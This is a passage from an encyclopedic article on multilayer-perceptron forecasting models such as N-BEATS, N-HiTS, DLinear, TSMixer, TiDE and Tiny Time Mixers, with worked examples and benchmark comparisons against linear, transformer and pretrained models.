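The plain network did worse than Naive 2, even though it had the same depth as the full network and could represent much the same functions. Adding either connection alone recovered most of the lost accuracy. This is strong evidence that the earlier difficulty was in training deep networks, as it had been in image recognition.

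The full generic model was an ensemble of 180 networks that differed in their random starting weights, the error measure used for training and the length of the window, which ranged from two to seven times the horizon. The forecast was the median of their outputs. It scored 0.797 on M4, and 0.795 when Oreshkin and colleagues added the networks from the version described below. Smyl's winning entry had scored 0.821. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Smyl had to forecast values that the organisers had not yet released, whereas the M4 test data were public by 2019. However, Oreshkin and colleagues chose their settings on a separate validation period, and N-BEATS also beat the best published results on the M3 data.

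### The trend and seasonal version

The learned curves of the generic model have no recognisable shape, so a forecaster cannot tell what each block contributes. Oreshkin and colleagues therefore made a second version with fixed curves. Its first three blocks can produce only a polynomial of low degree,

ŷ = θ₀ + θ₁t + θ₂t² + …, with t = 0, 1/H, 2/H, …, (H − 1)/H.

For the shop, H = 2 and t takes the values 0 and 0.5, so the trend forecast of 13.75 and 14.25 has θ₀ = 13.75 and θ₁ = 1. The next three blocks produce sums of waves,

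ŷ = Σ_i [θ_i cos(2πit) + θ′_i sin(2πit)], with i from 0 to H/2 − 1.

The network still calculates the coefficients from the window, so they differ from series to series.

This version scored 0.798 on M4, almost the same as the generic one, so using readable components barely reduced accuracy there. On validation data, combining one trend block with one seasonal block gave an sMAPE of 11.04%, compared with 11.19% for two seasonal blocks and 11.57% for two trend blocks.

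The split into trend and season is less strict than it appears in the formulas. With a horizon of 18 months, the waves in the seasonal blocks can add up to any path except for a component that alternates up and down every month, so these blocks could also represent a trend. They mostly do not need to, because the trend blocks come first and subtract the trend from the window.

### Pooling and interpolation in N-HiTS

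N-BEATS was designed for horizons of up to 48 steps. At 720 steps, the network has to output 720 separate numbers, which takes many weights and allows the forecast to jump from one step to the next. *N-HiTS* (Challu, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) kept the blocks, the subtraction and the sum, but changed what enters and leaves each block.

A pooling layer at the input divides the window into groups of k values and keeps only the largest in each group. With k = 8, a window of 720 values shrinks to 90. A first hidden layer of 512 units then needs 46,080 weights instead of 368,640 and still covers the whole window.

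At the exit, the block produces only a fraction r of the H forecasts and fills in the rest by drawing straight lines between them. If θ₁ and θ₂ are neighbouring outputs for the steps t₁ and t₂, the forecast for a step τ between them is

θ₁ + (θ₂ − θ₁)(τ − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁).

With r = 1/24 and H = 720, the block outputs 30 numbers. If two neighbouring numbers are 10 and 16, the forecast six steps after the first is 10 + (16 − 10) × 6/24 = 11.5.

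The first blocks have the coarsest pooling and the fewest outputs, so they can produce only slow movements. Later blocks work on the remainder at finer scales. Challu and colleagues found that the order matters significantly and that removing the slow movements first works best.

They also tested the two changes separately. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged over five datasets that they rescaled to a common size.

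| Version | 96 steps ahead | 720 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling and interpolation | 0.195 | 0.484 |
| Interpolation only | 0.196 | 0.498 |
| Pooling only | 0.192 | 0.518 |
| Neither (generic N-BEATS) | 0.196 | 0.548 |
| N-BEATS with trend and seasonal curves | 0.209 | 0.794 |

The changes made no real difference at 96 steps and reduced the error by about 12% at 720. That fits the explanation that they work by constraining a network that is too flexible at long horizons. The last row shows the risk of built-in assumptions. Polynomials and regular waves did not hurt accuracy on M4, but over 720 steps they did much worse than straight lines between a few learned points.

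### DLinear, a model without hidden units

Zeng and colleagues took simplification to its limit. Their DLinear model first splits the window into a trend and a remainder. The trend at each step is the average of the 25 values centred on it. Near the ends of the window there are too few neighbours, so the model repeats the first and last values, a procedure that *EMForecaster* (2025) writes out. If x is the window, t its trend and s = x − t the remainder, the forecast is

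ŷ = W_t t + W_s s.

Each matrix has one row for every future step and one column for every past step. With a window of 336 and a horizon of 96, each matrix has 96 × 336 = 32,256 weights. The two matrices together have 64,512, or 64,704 parameters with a bias for each output. The same weights serve every series in the dataset.

DLinear has no activation function, so it is a linear autoregression with 96 outputs. The split does not change this. A moving average is a weighted sum, so t = Ax for a fixed matrix A, and

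ŷ = [W_t A + W_s(I − A)]x,

where I is the matrix that leaves x unchanged. The bracket is a single matrix of 96 × 336 numbers. A plain linear map with half the weights can therefore compute everything that DLinear can.

The split can still change the result of training. Zeng and colleagues compared DLinear with the plain linear map at a horizon of 720 steps. On electricity consumption, both had a mean squared error of 0.203. On exchange rates, DLinear's error was 0.643 and the plain map's was 0.964. Since the two models can represent the same forecasts, the gap must come from the weights they reach in training. Zeng and colleagues recommend the split for data with a clear trend.

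Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *TSMixer* that a linear map can forecast any exactly repeating series without error if the window covers a full cycle, because it can give a weight of 1 to a value from the same point in an earlier cycle and 0 to the others. They also prove that if a series is a repeating pattern with period P plus a trend that changes by at most K per step, some linear map has an error of at most K(i + min(i, P)) at step i of the forecast. For hourly data with a daily cycle and a trend that changes by at most 0.01 per hour, that map's error 96 hours ahead is at most 0.01 × (96 + 24) = 1.2.

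Zeng and colleagues gave their linear models 336 past values because the models underfit with short windows. The researchers acknowledge that a single linear layer has trouble with sudden changes in a series.

FITS, another linear model, converts the window into waves of different frequencies, applies a linear map to them and converts the result back into values over time, according to *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024). It can also discard the highest-frequency waves, so it needs fewer weights.

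### Normalising the window

The output of a sigmoid network levels off outside the range of its training data. Smyl's method avoided this problem by dividing each window by its latest level. Newer models adjust each window in a similar way, but without a smoothing formula.

The simplest version is NLinear, also by Zeng and colleagues. It subtracts the window's last value from every value, applies a linear map and adds the last value back:

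ŷ = W(x − x_L) + x_L.

If every value in the window rises by 100, the differences stay the same and the forecast rises by exactly 100.

The most widely used version is reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which Taesung Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021. It removes the scale as well as the level. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the window, the network receives

x′ = γ(x − μ)/(σ + ε) + β,

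where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero and training sets γ and β. The model then applies the reverse calculation to the network's output, with the same μ and σ.

For the shop's window of 11, 13, 12 and 14, μ = 12.5 and σ ≈ 1.118. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the network receives −1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and 1.34. If it outputs 0.45 and 2.24, the forecasts are 12.5 + 1.118 × 0.45 ≈ 13 and 12.5 + 1.118 × 2.24 ≈ 15. If another shop's sales are exactly 100 higher in every month, the network receives the same four inputs and the forecasts are 113 and 115. Likewise, a steady rise from 50 to 53 produces the same inputs as one from 10 to 13, so the network no longer has to extrapolate to follow the rise.

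After normalisation, the network cannot use the level of the series, even when the level is informative. Suppose a shop can sell at most 54 items a month. Sales that rise from 10 to 13 can continue to rise, but sales that rise from 50 to 53 must soon stop rising, and the two windows are identical after normalisation. Yu, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models*, object that RevIN treats changes in mean and variance as disturbances to remove, although on some datasets they help to predict what comes next. Their variant, α-RevIN, removes only part of the mean and variance, with a fixed strength between no normalisation and full RevIN.

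### Mixing across time and variables

The models described so far forecast each series from its own past. TSMixer, by Chen and colleagues, applies the idea of MLP-Mixer to a table with a row for each of L time steps and a column for each of C variables, such as sales, price and temperature.

Its layers work as in MLP-Mixer, with time steps in place of image patches. A time-mixing part combines the L values in each column, and a feature-mixing part combines the C values in each row. In formulas,

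U = X + f(WX), and then z = u + MLP(u) for every row u of U,

where W is an L × L matrix and f is an activation function. After several such layers, a linear map along time turns the L rows into H rows, which gives an H × C table of forecasts.

The feature-mixing MLP has a hidden layer, so it can learn rules that a linear model cannot, such as the earlier one about price cuts and advertising. TSMixer also has residual connections, so if the mixing parts output zero, only the linear map remains. The model can therefore fall back on a linear forecast when there is nothing more to learn.

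Feature mixing, which combines information across variables, did not always help. On seven standard long-horizon datasets, TSMixer did about as well as a version without it. On the Walmart sales data from the M5 competition, feature mixing cut the competition's error measure from 0.960 to 0.737. The other variables in that dataset included prices, which affect sales directly. The error fell further, to 0.640, when Chen and colleagues added events known in advance and fixed facts such as the store's location.

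Das, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Forecasting with TiDE*, also use such information, but their model takes one series at a time and does not mix it with the others. It works in five steps:

1. A small MLP compresses the known variables at each time step, past and future, into a few numbers. Ten variables over a window of 720 and a horizon of 96 would be 8,160 inputs. Two numbers per step reduce this to 1,632.
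2. An encoder, made of MLPs with residual connections, receives these numbers, the window and any fixed facts about the series, and turns them into one list of numbers.
3. A decoder of the same kind turns that list into p numbers for each of the H future steps.
4. A last small MLP forecasts each future step from its p numbers and the compressed variables for that same step.
5. A linear map from the window to the horizon adds its own forecast.

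The fourth step gives future events a short path to the forecast. Das and colleagues use the example of Mother's Day, which strongly affects the sales of certain gifts on one known date. Without the short path, that signal would have to pass through the encoder and decoder without being lost. The fifth step guarantees that TiDE can represent any plain linear model, so the MLPs only have to learn what a linear model misses.

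The mixer idea has spread to other settings. *Mixing It Up* (2025) explores mixers for measurements taken at irregular times, and *TSKANMixer* (2025) combines TSMixer with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn their one-variable functions during training.

### Tiny Time Mixers

All of these models need training on the forecaster's own data or on a collection like it, but Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), which Vijay Ekambaram and colleagues published in 2024, is already trained on a large collection of series from many fields. A forecaster with 60 observations can apply it directly or adjust it slightly, without fitting all its weights. *Foundation Models for Time Series* (2025) lists TTM as the only non-transformer model in its survey.

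The model has 1 to 36 million weights and biases, depending on the version, according to Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*. It builds on a different model, also called TSMixer, that Ekambaram's group published in 2023. The network cuts the window into patches, short runs of neighbouring values, and its MLPs mix values within each patch, across patches and across variables. Between the MLPs, small gates control how strongly each feature counts. The layers use patches of different lengths, so some handle fine detail and others slower movements.

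Training on many kinds of data creates a problem of time scale. A daily cycle takes 24 steps in hourly data and 96 steps in data recorded every 15 minutes, but the network receives only the values, not the interval between them. TTM addresses this in two ways. Its training data includes extra series made by converting frequent measurements into less frequent ones, so one 15-minute series can also provide an hourly one. The model also puts a learned code for the time scale in front of the patches, so the network can treat the same numbers differently in hourly and daily data.

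### Designs of 2026

Three models of 2026 keep ordinary layers and change how they use the variables, the training or the time scales.

XLinear changes how outside variables affect the forecast. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *XLinear*, start from cases where the influence runs one way, as when the weather affects the temperature of a lake. Their model converts the lake's window into d numbers, X, and adds d trainable numbers, g, called a global token. An MLP with a sigmoid at the end then calculates a gate between 0 and 1 for each of these 2d numbers and multiplies them by it:

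[X′, g′] = σ(W₂ ReLU(W₁[X, g])) × [X, g].

A second gate of the same form works across variables, combining g′ with the weather series E to produce an updated token g″. A linear layer then forecasts all H steps from X′ and g″. The weather reaches the forecast only through the token, which keeps noise in the weather data out of the lake's own history. The gates also give an MLP some of what attention offers, since the factor applied to one input depends on the others.

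STAIR, by Yu and colleagues, changes the order of training. They describe a linear forecast of C variables as one large matrix made of C × C blocks, where each block holds the weights from one variable's past to another's future. With 321 electricity customers, a window of 96 and a horizon of 96, the choices differ enormously in size:

| Model | Weights |
|---|---|
| One block shared by all variables | 9,216 |
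| A separate block for each variable | 2,958,336 |
| Every variable affects every other | 949,625,856 |

A shared block has the most data per weight but treats all variables alike, while a full matrix is the most flexible option but overfits easily. STAIR first trains one small MLP on all the variables, then gives each variable its own copy and continues training, and finally trains a correction that uses the other variables. Each stage starts from a forecast that already works, so the weights more prone to overfitting only have to fit the remaining error. Yu and colleagues order the stages by how reliable they expect each kind of information to be.

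*MSMIXER* (Cherif, 2026) also uses several time scales. Its model, MSMixer, feeds a window of 336 values to three MLPs in parallel. The first receives all 336 values, the second receives 84 averages of four values each, and the third receives 21 averages of 16. Unlike the blocks of N-HiTS, the MLPs do not pass remainders to each other. The model combines their forecasts using three trained weights that add up to 1, then uses another trained weight to blend the result with the forecast of a DLinear model. With a horizon of 96, it has 111,859 trainable parameters, 58% of them in the DLinear part.

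The weights that combine the scales mattered little. They started at one third each, and after training the full-resolution MLP's weight was between 0.36 and 0.39 on every dataset, so a plain average would have been almost the same. The better justification for the DLinear part is the one that applies to TiDE and TSMixer, that a direct linear path leaves the MLPs less to learn. Cherif instead argues that averaging hides trends that span the whole window, which is doubtful because 21 averages of 16 values still cover all 336 steps, and the first MLP receives every value anyway.

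## How multilayer models compare with linear models, transformers and pretrained models

In 2022, most new models for long-horizon forecasting were transformers such as Informer and Autoformer. That year Zeng and colleagues published DLinear, which has no hidden units, and their linear models beat these much larger transformers by a large margin. Researchers have argued since about whether attention, or any nonlinear layer, improves forecasts enough to justify the extra computation.

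### The linear result

Most of the argument rests on a test that the Informer paper made standard in 2021. A model forecasts 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead on a few public datasets. Researchers rescale each series by its mean and standard deviation in the training period, then average the squared errors over all series and test windows. A forecast that always gives the average therefore scores about 1, if the test period resembles the training period. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, list the usual datasets:

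| Dataset | Series | Interval | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 (electricity transformers) | 7 each | 1 hour | 17,420 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 (the same, more often) | 7 each | 15 minutes | 69,680 |
| Weather | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 |
| Electricity | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 |
| Traffic | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 |
| Exchange | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 |

Zeng and colleagues suspected that earlier transformers had compared well with other models mainly because they forecast the whole horizon in one pass, while the other models used iterated forecasts. DLinear also forecasts the whole horizon in one pass, so comparing it with transformers removed that advantage. The paper presented the linear models as a baseline that new designs should beat.

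Later linear models are much smaller. With a window and a horizon of 720 steps, a full linear map has 519,120 weights and biases, while SparseTSF, one of the models that Ait Yahia and colleagues examined, has 925. For hourly data, SparseTSF cuts the window into 30 days and forecasts each hour of the day from the same hour on earlier days. All 24 hours share one 30 × 30 matrix, which has 900 weights, and a smoothing filter adds 25. Such a model can compete only if the data consist largely of daily cycles and slow changes in level, as most of these datasets seem to, although exchange rates have no stable cycle.

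### The transformers' reply

PatchTST, published in 2023, uses attention to compare overlapping patches of a series, whereas earlier transformers compared single time steps. Each patch has 16 values and a new one starts every eight steps, so a window of 336 values becomes 42 patches. Attention then makes 42² = 1,764 comparisons instead of 336² = 112,896, and each patch is more informative than one value because it contains a short stretch of the curve. The model forecasts every series separately with the same weights, normalises each window with RevIN and ends in a linear layer that outputs the forecast for the whole horizon.

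*Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series* (2024), a critique of the linear model FITS, gives these mean squared errors:

| Model | Weather, 96 steps | Weather, 720 steps | Traffic, 96 steps | Traffic, 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 0.259 | 0.465 | 2.723 | 2.811 |
| DLinear | 0.176 | 0.323 | 0.410 | 0.466 |
| FITS (linear) | 0.143 | 0.308 | 0.386 | 0.449 |
| PatchTST, 64 patches | 0.149 | 0.314 | 0.360 | 0.432 |

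PatchTST beat DLinear on both Traffic and Weather, by 12% on Traffic at 96 steps. On Weather, FITS was slightly better than PatchTST, and the gap between FITS and DLinear was larger than the gap between FITS and PatchTST. Attention cannot explain the larger gap, because FITS and DLinear are both linear apart from normalisation. Window length, normalisation and training settings matter at least as much as attention on this dataset.

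The amount of data may explain why the transformer did best on Traffic. PatchTST does not combine Traffic's 862 series, so it cannot use the relations between them. But it trains on all of them, and Traffic has about 15 million values, compared with 1.1 million for Weather.

iTransformer, from 2024, does combine the series. Each variable's whole window becomes one position, and attention compares the variables with each other. The MLP in each transformer block then processes one variable's entire history at a time, so the work across time that attention does in PatchTST falls to an ordinary feed-forward network.

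The designs have also converged from the other side. TimeAlign trains an MLP on patches using an extra branch, then forecasts with the MLP alone. It is one of the much-cited 2026 methods in *TSFLab* (2026), a workbench for forecasting research. *OrangeTree* (November 2026) again presented a mainly linear model, combined with decision trees, as a rival to heavy transformers.

### When each kind of model wins

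Linear models have trouble with series that have no regular cycle, and with groups of series whose cycles differ, according to *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023). The second difficulty arises because one set of weights has to serve every series. Suppose that one series repeats every 24 steps and another every 25. The rule

ŷ_t = y_{t−24} + y_{t−25} − y_{t−49}

is exact for both, because two of its terms always cancel. But if each value contains independent noise, the forecast now contains the noise of three values instead of one. A third cycle length raises the number of terms to seven. A nonlinear model can in principle recognise the cycle from the window and copy a single value.

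Garcia and Remy (2026), in *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting*, tested such conditions on simulated data with known rules. They used ten series with 20 features each, 2,500 days for training and a window of ten days. The table gives the correlation between each model's forecasts and the best possible forecasts, which in this setting have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes. Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

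| What determines the outcome | Lasso | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The series' own features, added up | 0.995 | 0.435 | 0.693 |
| The same features one day earlier | 0.996 | 0.438 | 0.734 |
| Features of other series | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.589 |
| One feature multiplied by the sign of another | about 0 | about 0 | 0.493 |

The transformer, which used attention across both days and series, was the only model to detect the interaction between features. Lasso was by far the best on linear rules and also did best when the data mixed all the rules. The MLP did best only when the outcome depended on other series' features from the day before, a rule the transformer barely detected.

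This plain MLP received all 10 × 10 × 20 = 2,000 inputs in one list, so its first layer of 512 units had over a million weights. Garcia and Remy did not test a model such as TSMixer, which avoids this problem by sharing weights. The transformer's advantage also shrank as noise increased. When the best possible forecast had a correlation of only 0.05 with the outcome, the scores for the rule about other series were 0.047 for Lasso, 0.044 for the MLP and 0.050 for the transformer.

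### What the benchmarks can show

The standard datasets contain less evidence than their size suggests. The test period of ETTh1 is four months, or about 2,880 hours, which is enough for only four non-overlapping 720-hour forecasts. The protocol moves the window forward one hour at a time, producing 2,161 forecasts, but neighbouring ones cover almost the same hours. All seven series also come from the same electricity transformer. A 1% difference between two models could easily reverse in a different four-month test period.

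Published differences are often smaller than that. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) gives an example of a typical results table, in which three recent methods have errors of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on ETTm1 at 96 steps. At 720 steps, one method has the lowest squared error and another has the lowest absolute error.

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto also cite *There are no Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), in which Brigato and colleagues found that no model consistently beat the others across datasets, horizons and conditions. Brigato and colleagues warned that new models may increasingly depend on complex designs and on settings chosen for each dataset. Researchers usually know their own model best, and if they tune it more carefully than its rivals, it can come out 1% ahead without being a better design.

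Errors in the evaluation code can have a similar effect. Ait Yahia and colleagues describe a bug that drops the last batch of test windows. With 256 windows per batch, the 2,161 forecasts above would lose their last 113, about 5% of the test, and with 32 per batch they would lose 17. Two groups that use different batch sizes would test on different data without noticing.

Claims about model size are unreliable too. In an audit of 16 code repositories, Ait Yahia and colleagues found that reported parameter counts differed by factors of up to 289. Some of these gaps come from different counting conventions. For example, one paper reported 840 parameters for FITS, while the audit counted 1,680 in the code, because FITS uses complex-valued weights, which the paper counted as one parameter each and the audit as two.

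Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto want researchers to report when a model fails, whether its forecasts preserve trends and seasons, and whether they help someone make a decision. They argue that a forecast that smooths over abrupt changes may be more useful than one with a lower squared error. That is plausible for some purposes, but the argument could be used to excuse almost any inaccurate forecast unless someone measures usefulness directly. Their paper doesn't measure it, but a battery trading study discussed below does.

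This undermines most later claims that one good model is slightly better than another, but not the 2022 result, because Zeng and colleagues reported large margins and argued that a very simple model had been overlooked.

### Inside a forecasting transformer

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, examined PatchTST's internal signals to find out why linear models stay competitive. Language models appear to represent more features than they have units by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. If forecasting does not need superposition, a transformer has fewer ways to beat a simple model.

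Yıldırım trained PatchTST with a single transformer layer, then trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the signals in PatchTST's MLP as combinations of a few features from a learned dictionary. When Yıldırım replaced the original signals with the reconstructed ones, a dictionary half the size of the MLP layer and one four times the layer's size gave forecast errors that differed by only 0.214% on average. If many features overlapped, the larger dictionary should have separated more of them and preserved the forecasts better. Multiplying the ten most active features by five moved the forecasts by about 0.03 standard deviations.

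The explanation is weakest on Traffic, the dataset where transformers do best. Yıldırım describes the one-layer model as broadly comparable to the published PatchTST. This is true on Weather, but on Traffic the one-layer model's errors are 5% to 8% higher than PatchTST's published errors for the same window length (0.3895 against 0.367 at 96 steps, for example). The larger PatchTST model seems to have learned something from Traffic that the one-layer model did not, and analyzing the one-layer model cannot show what it was.

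*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) tested how well simple classifiers could read properties of a series from PatchTST's signals. Before the signals reached the attention and feed-forward layers, a linear classifier could read the direction of the trend with at least 97.9% accuracy. It read volatility much less well at that point, but its accuracy rose by 2.9 to 34.5 percentage points after the feed-forward layer, depending on the dataset. A small MLP could read volatility even before those layers. The nonlinear layers therefore made volatility easier for PatchTST's linear output layer to use, but a linear model can already use the trend, which matters a lot in these benchmarks.

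### Pretrained models against classical methods

Pretrained forecasting models are hard to test fairly because their training data may include the test data. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% could change the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

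Ebrahim and colleagues avoided the problem by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes, including seasonal series, sudden jumps, growth that levels off and sporadic demand. Each series had 24 to 200 observations, and the models had to forecast the next 12. The study tested TimesFM-3, a transformer with 330 million parameters that Google released in August 2026, against ARIMA, exponential smoothing, Theta, the average of these three, and the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last seasonal cycle. Software chose the form of each classical model.

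TimesFM-3, a pretrained model, had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and a classical method had the lowest in the other 20. TimesFM-3 was more consistent, with an error never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while automatic ARIMA's reached 2.22 times. ARIMA forecast poorly when it had only two seasonal cycles to learn from, because the program then chose a non-seasonal model. With at least four cycles of the seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's.

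This consistency depends partly on Ebrahim and colleagues having given the classical methods the length of the season. In a variant where those methods had to test for a season, the worst ratios were almost equal, at 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for ARIMA. ARIMA had not improved, but the seasonal naive forecast it was compared with had become less accurate. The pretrained model also became less reliable further ahead. On series that had levelled off near 200, its average forecast fell to 128 by step 48.

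Ebrahim and colleagues also used 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, and cut the history short to see how much each method needed. The table gives the MASE:

| Months of history | TimesFM-3 | Automatic ARIMA | Average of three classical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.046 | 1.175 | 1.096 |
| 48 | 0.961 | 1.019 | 0.955 |
| 96 | 0.942 | 0.979 | 0.947 |
| All (median 281) | 0.929 | 0.939 | 0.929 |

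Pretraining helped most when there was little history, and the classical average caught up once 48 months were available. On the main M4 measure, TimesFM-3 scored 0.862 with the full history, worse than the 0.848 of Smyl's winning entry from 2018. The study did not include a multilayer model, but N-BEATS would probably have beaten TimesFM-3 here, since it beat Smyl's method on the full M4 data.

A final test used 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period later than the documented training data. ARIMA's MASE was 0.540 and TimesFM-3's was 0.607, a difference that was not statistically significant. The licence for TimesFM-3's weights forbids commercial use, so many forecasters cannot use the model.

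### Small networks against pretrained models

*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) directly compares foundation models with an MLP on forecasts of the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025. The MLP has two hidden layers and about 0.4 million parameters. It takes in past prices, forecasts of demand and renewable generation, fuel and carbon prices, and the day of the week, and outputs the four parameters of a probability distribution for each hour.

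They compared it with a linear regression on the same inputs and with nine pretrained models or variants. The table gives the mean absolute error for some of them.

| Model | Type | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Pretrained on artificial tables | 12.59 | 13.25 | 11.18 |
| Feed-forward network | Trained on each market | 14.58 | 14.97 | 12.66 |
| Linear regression | Trained on each market | 15.93 | 14.86 | 13.33 |
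| Chronos-2 | Pretrained on time series | 16.13 | 14.76 | 12.94 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained on time series | 18.79 | 16.82 | 13.88 |
| Moirai-2 | Pretrained on time series | 21.84 | 18.21 | 15.33 |

TabPFN-3 is a transformer that receives 1,449 past days, each with its inputs and prices, and predicts the next day's prices without updating its weights. Its errors were 11% to 14% lower than those of the feed-forward network. Leakage cannot explain this, because TabPFN-3 was trained only on artificial data. The models pretrained on time series did worse than TabPFN-3. Chronos-2 did slightly better than the feed-forward network in Poland but worse in the other two markets, and TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2 did worse than the network in all three.

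Moirai-2, the least accurate, received only past prices. This fits the objection of Dai and colleagues that a short run of numbers is not enough to identify the kind of process that produced it. A network trained on one market does not have to infer the process from a short run, and it can use the demand and weather-dependent supply that drive the price.

Lipiecki and Weron then used the forecasts to trade electricity with a simulated battery. When the trader accepted any price, TabPFN-3 earned 131,919 euros in Germany over the five years and the feed-forward network earned 130,434. When the trader set the strictest price limits, the network earned more than every other model in all three markets, beating the next best by under 1% in Germany, about 2% in Poland and 11% in Spain. Less accurate forecasts sometimes earned more because the strategy depended on the whole predicted distribution,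 not just its middle.

A small trained network is therefore still a sound choice for a market with several years of data and informative outside variables. It also needs little memory: at four bytes per parameter, 0.4 million parameters take up 1.6 megabytes, compared with about 1.3 gigabytes for TimesFM-3. However, it takes more work to prepare than TabPFN-3. Lipiecki and Weron ran four searches of 500 trials each year to choose the network's settings and retrained it every day, while TabPFN-3 needed neither the searches nor the retraining.

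MLPs can also be pretrained. Laglil and colleagues compared a recent Tiny Time Mixers model, TTM-R3-PT, with Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 144,000 series. Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters, more than three times as many as the largest Tiny Time Mixers model. In April 2026, Chronos-2 ranked first among the benchmark's pretrained models and TTM-R3-PT fifth. The table gives the error of both models' probability forecasts as a fraction of the seasonal naive forecast's error.

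| Dataset size | TTM-R3-PT, no further training | TTM-R3-PT, all weights retrained | Chronos-2, no further training | Chronos-2, all weights retrained | Chronos-2, small correction trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.494 | 0.492 | 0.423 | 0.577 | 0.477 |
| Medium | 0.391 | 0.391 | 0.364 | 0.387 | 0.357 |
| Large | 0.355 | 0.350 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.301 |

The last column refers to LoRA, which leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. With the correction size Laglil and colleagues used, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers for a 512 × 512 matrix instead of 262,144.

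Without further training, the MLP-based model's error was 17% higher than that of Chronos-2 on small datasets, 7% higher on medium ones and 15% higher on large ones. Both models had been trained on part of the benchmark's training data, so Laglil and colleagues caution against comparing them directly. Their comparisons of each model with its own retrained version are more reliable. Retraining all the weights made Chronos-2 much worse on small datasets, a sign of overfitting, but barely changed the performance of the smaller MLP-based model.

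The gap also varied with the subject of the data. On economic and financial series, the MLP-based TTM-R3-PT had an error of 0.746, against 0.603 for Chronos-2, a transformer several times its size, so Chronos-2 was clearly the better choice. On medium-range transport forecasts, the two models did about equally well, with errors of 0.143 for TTM-R3-PT and 0.146 for Chronos-2.
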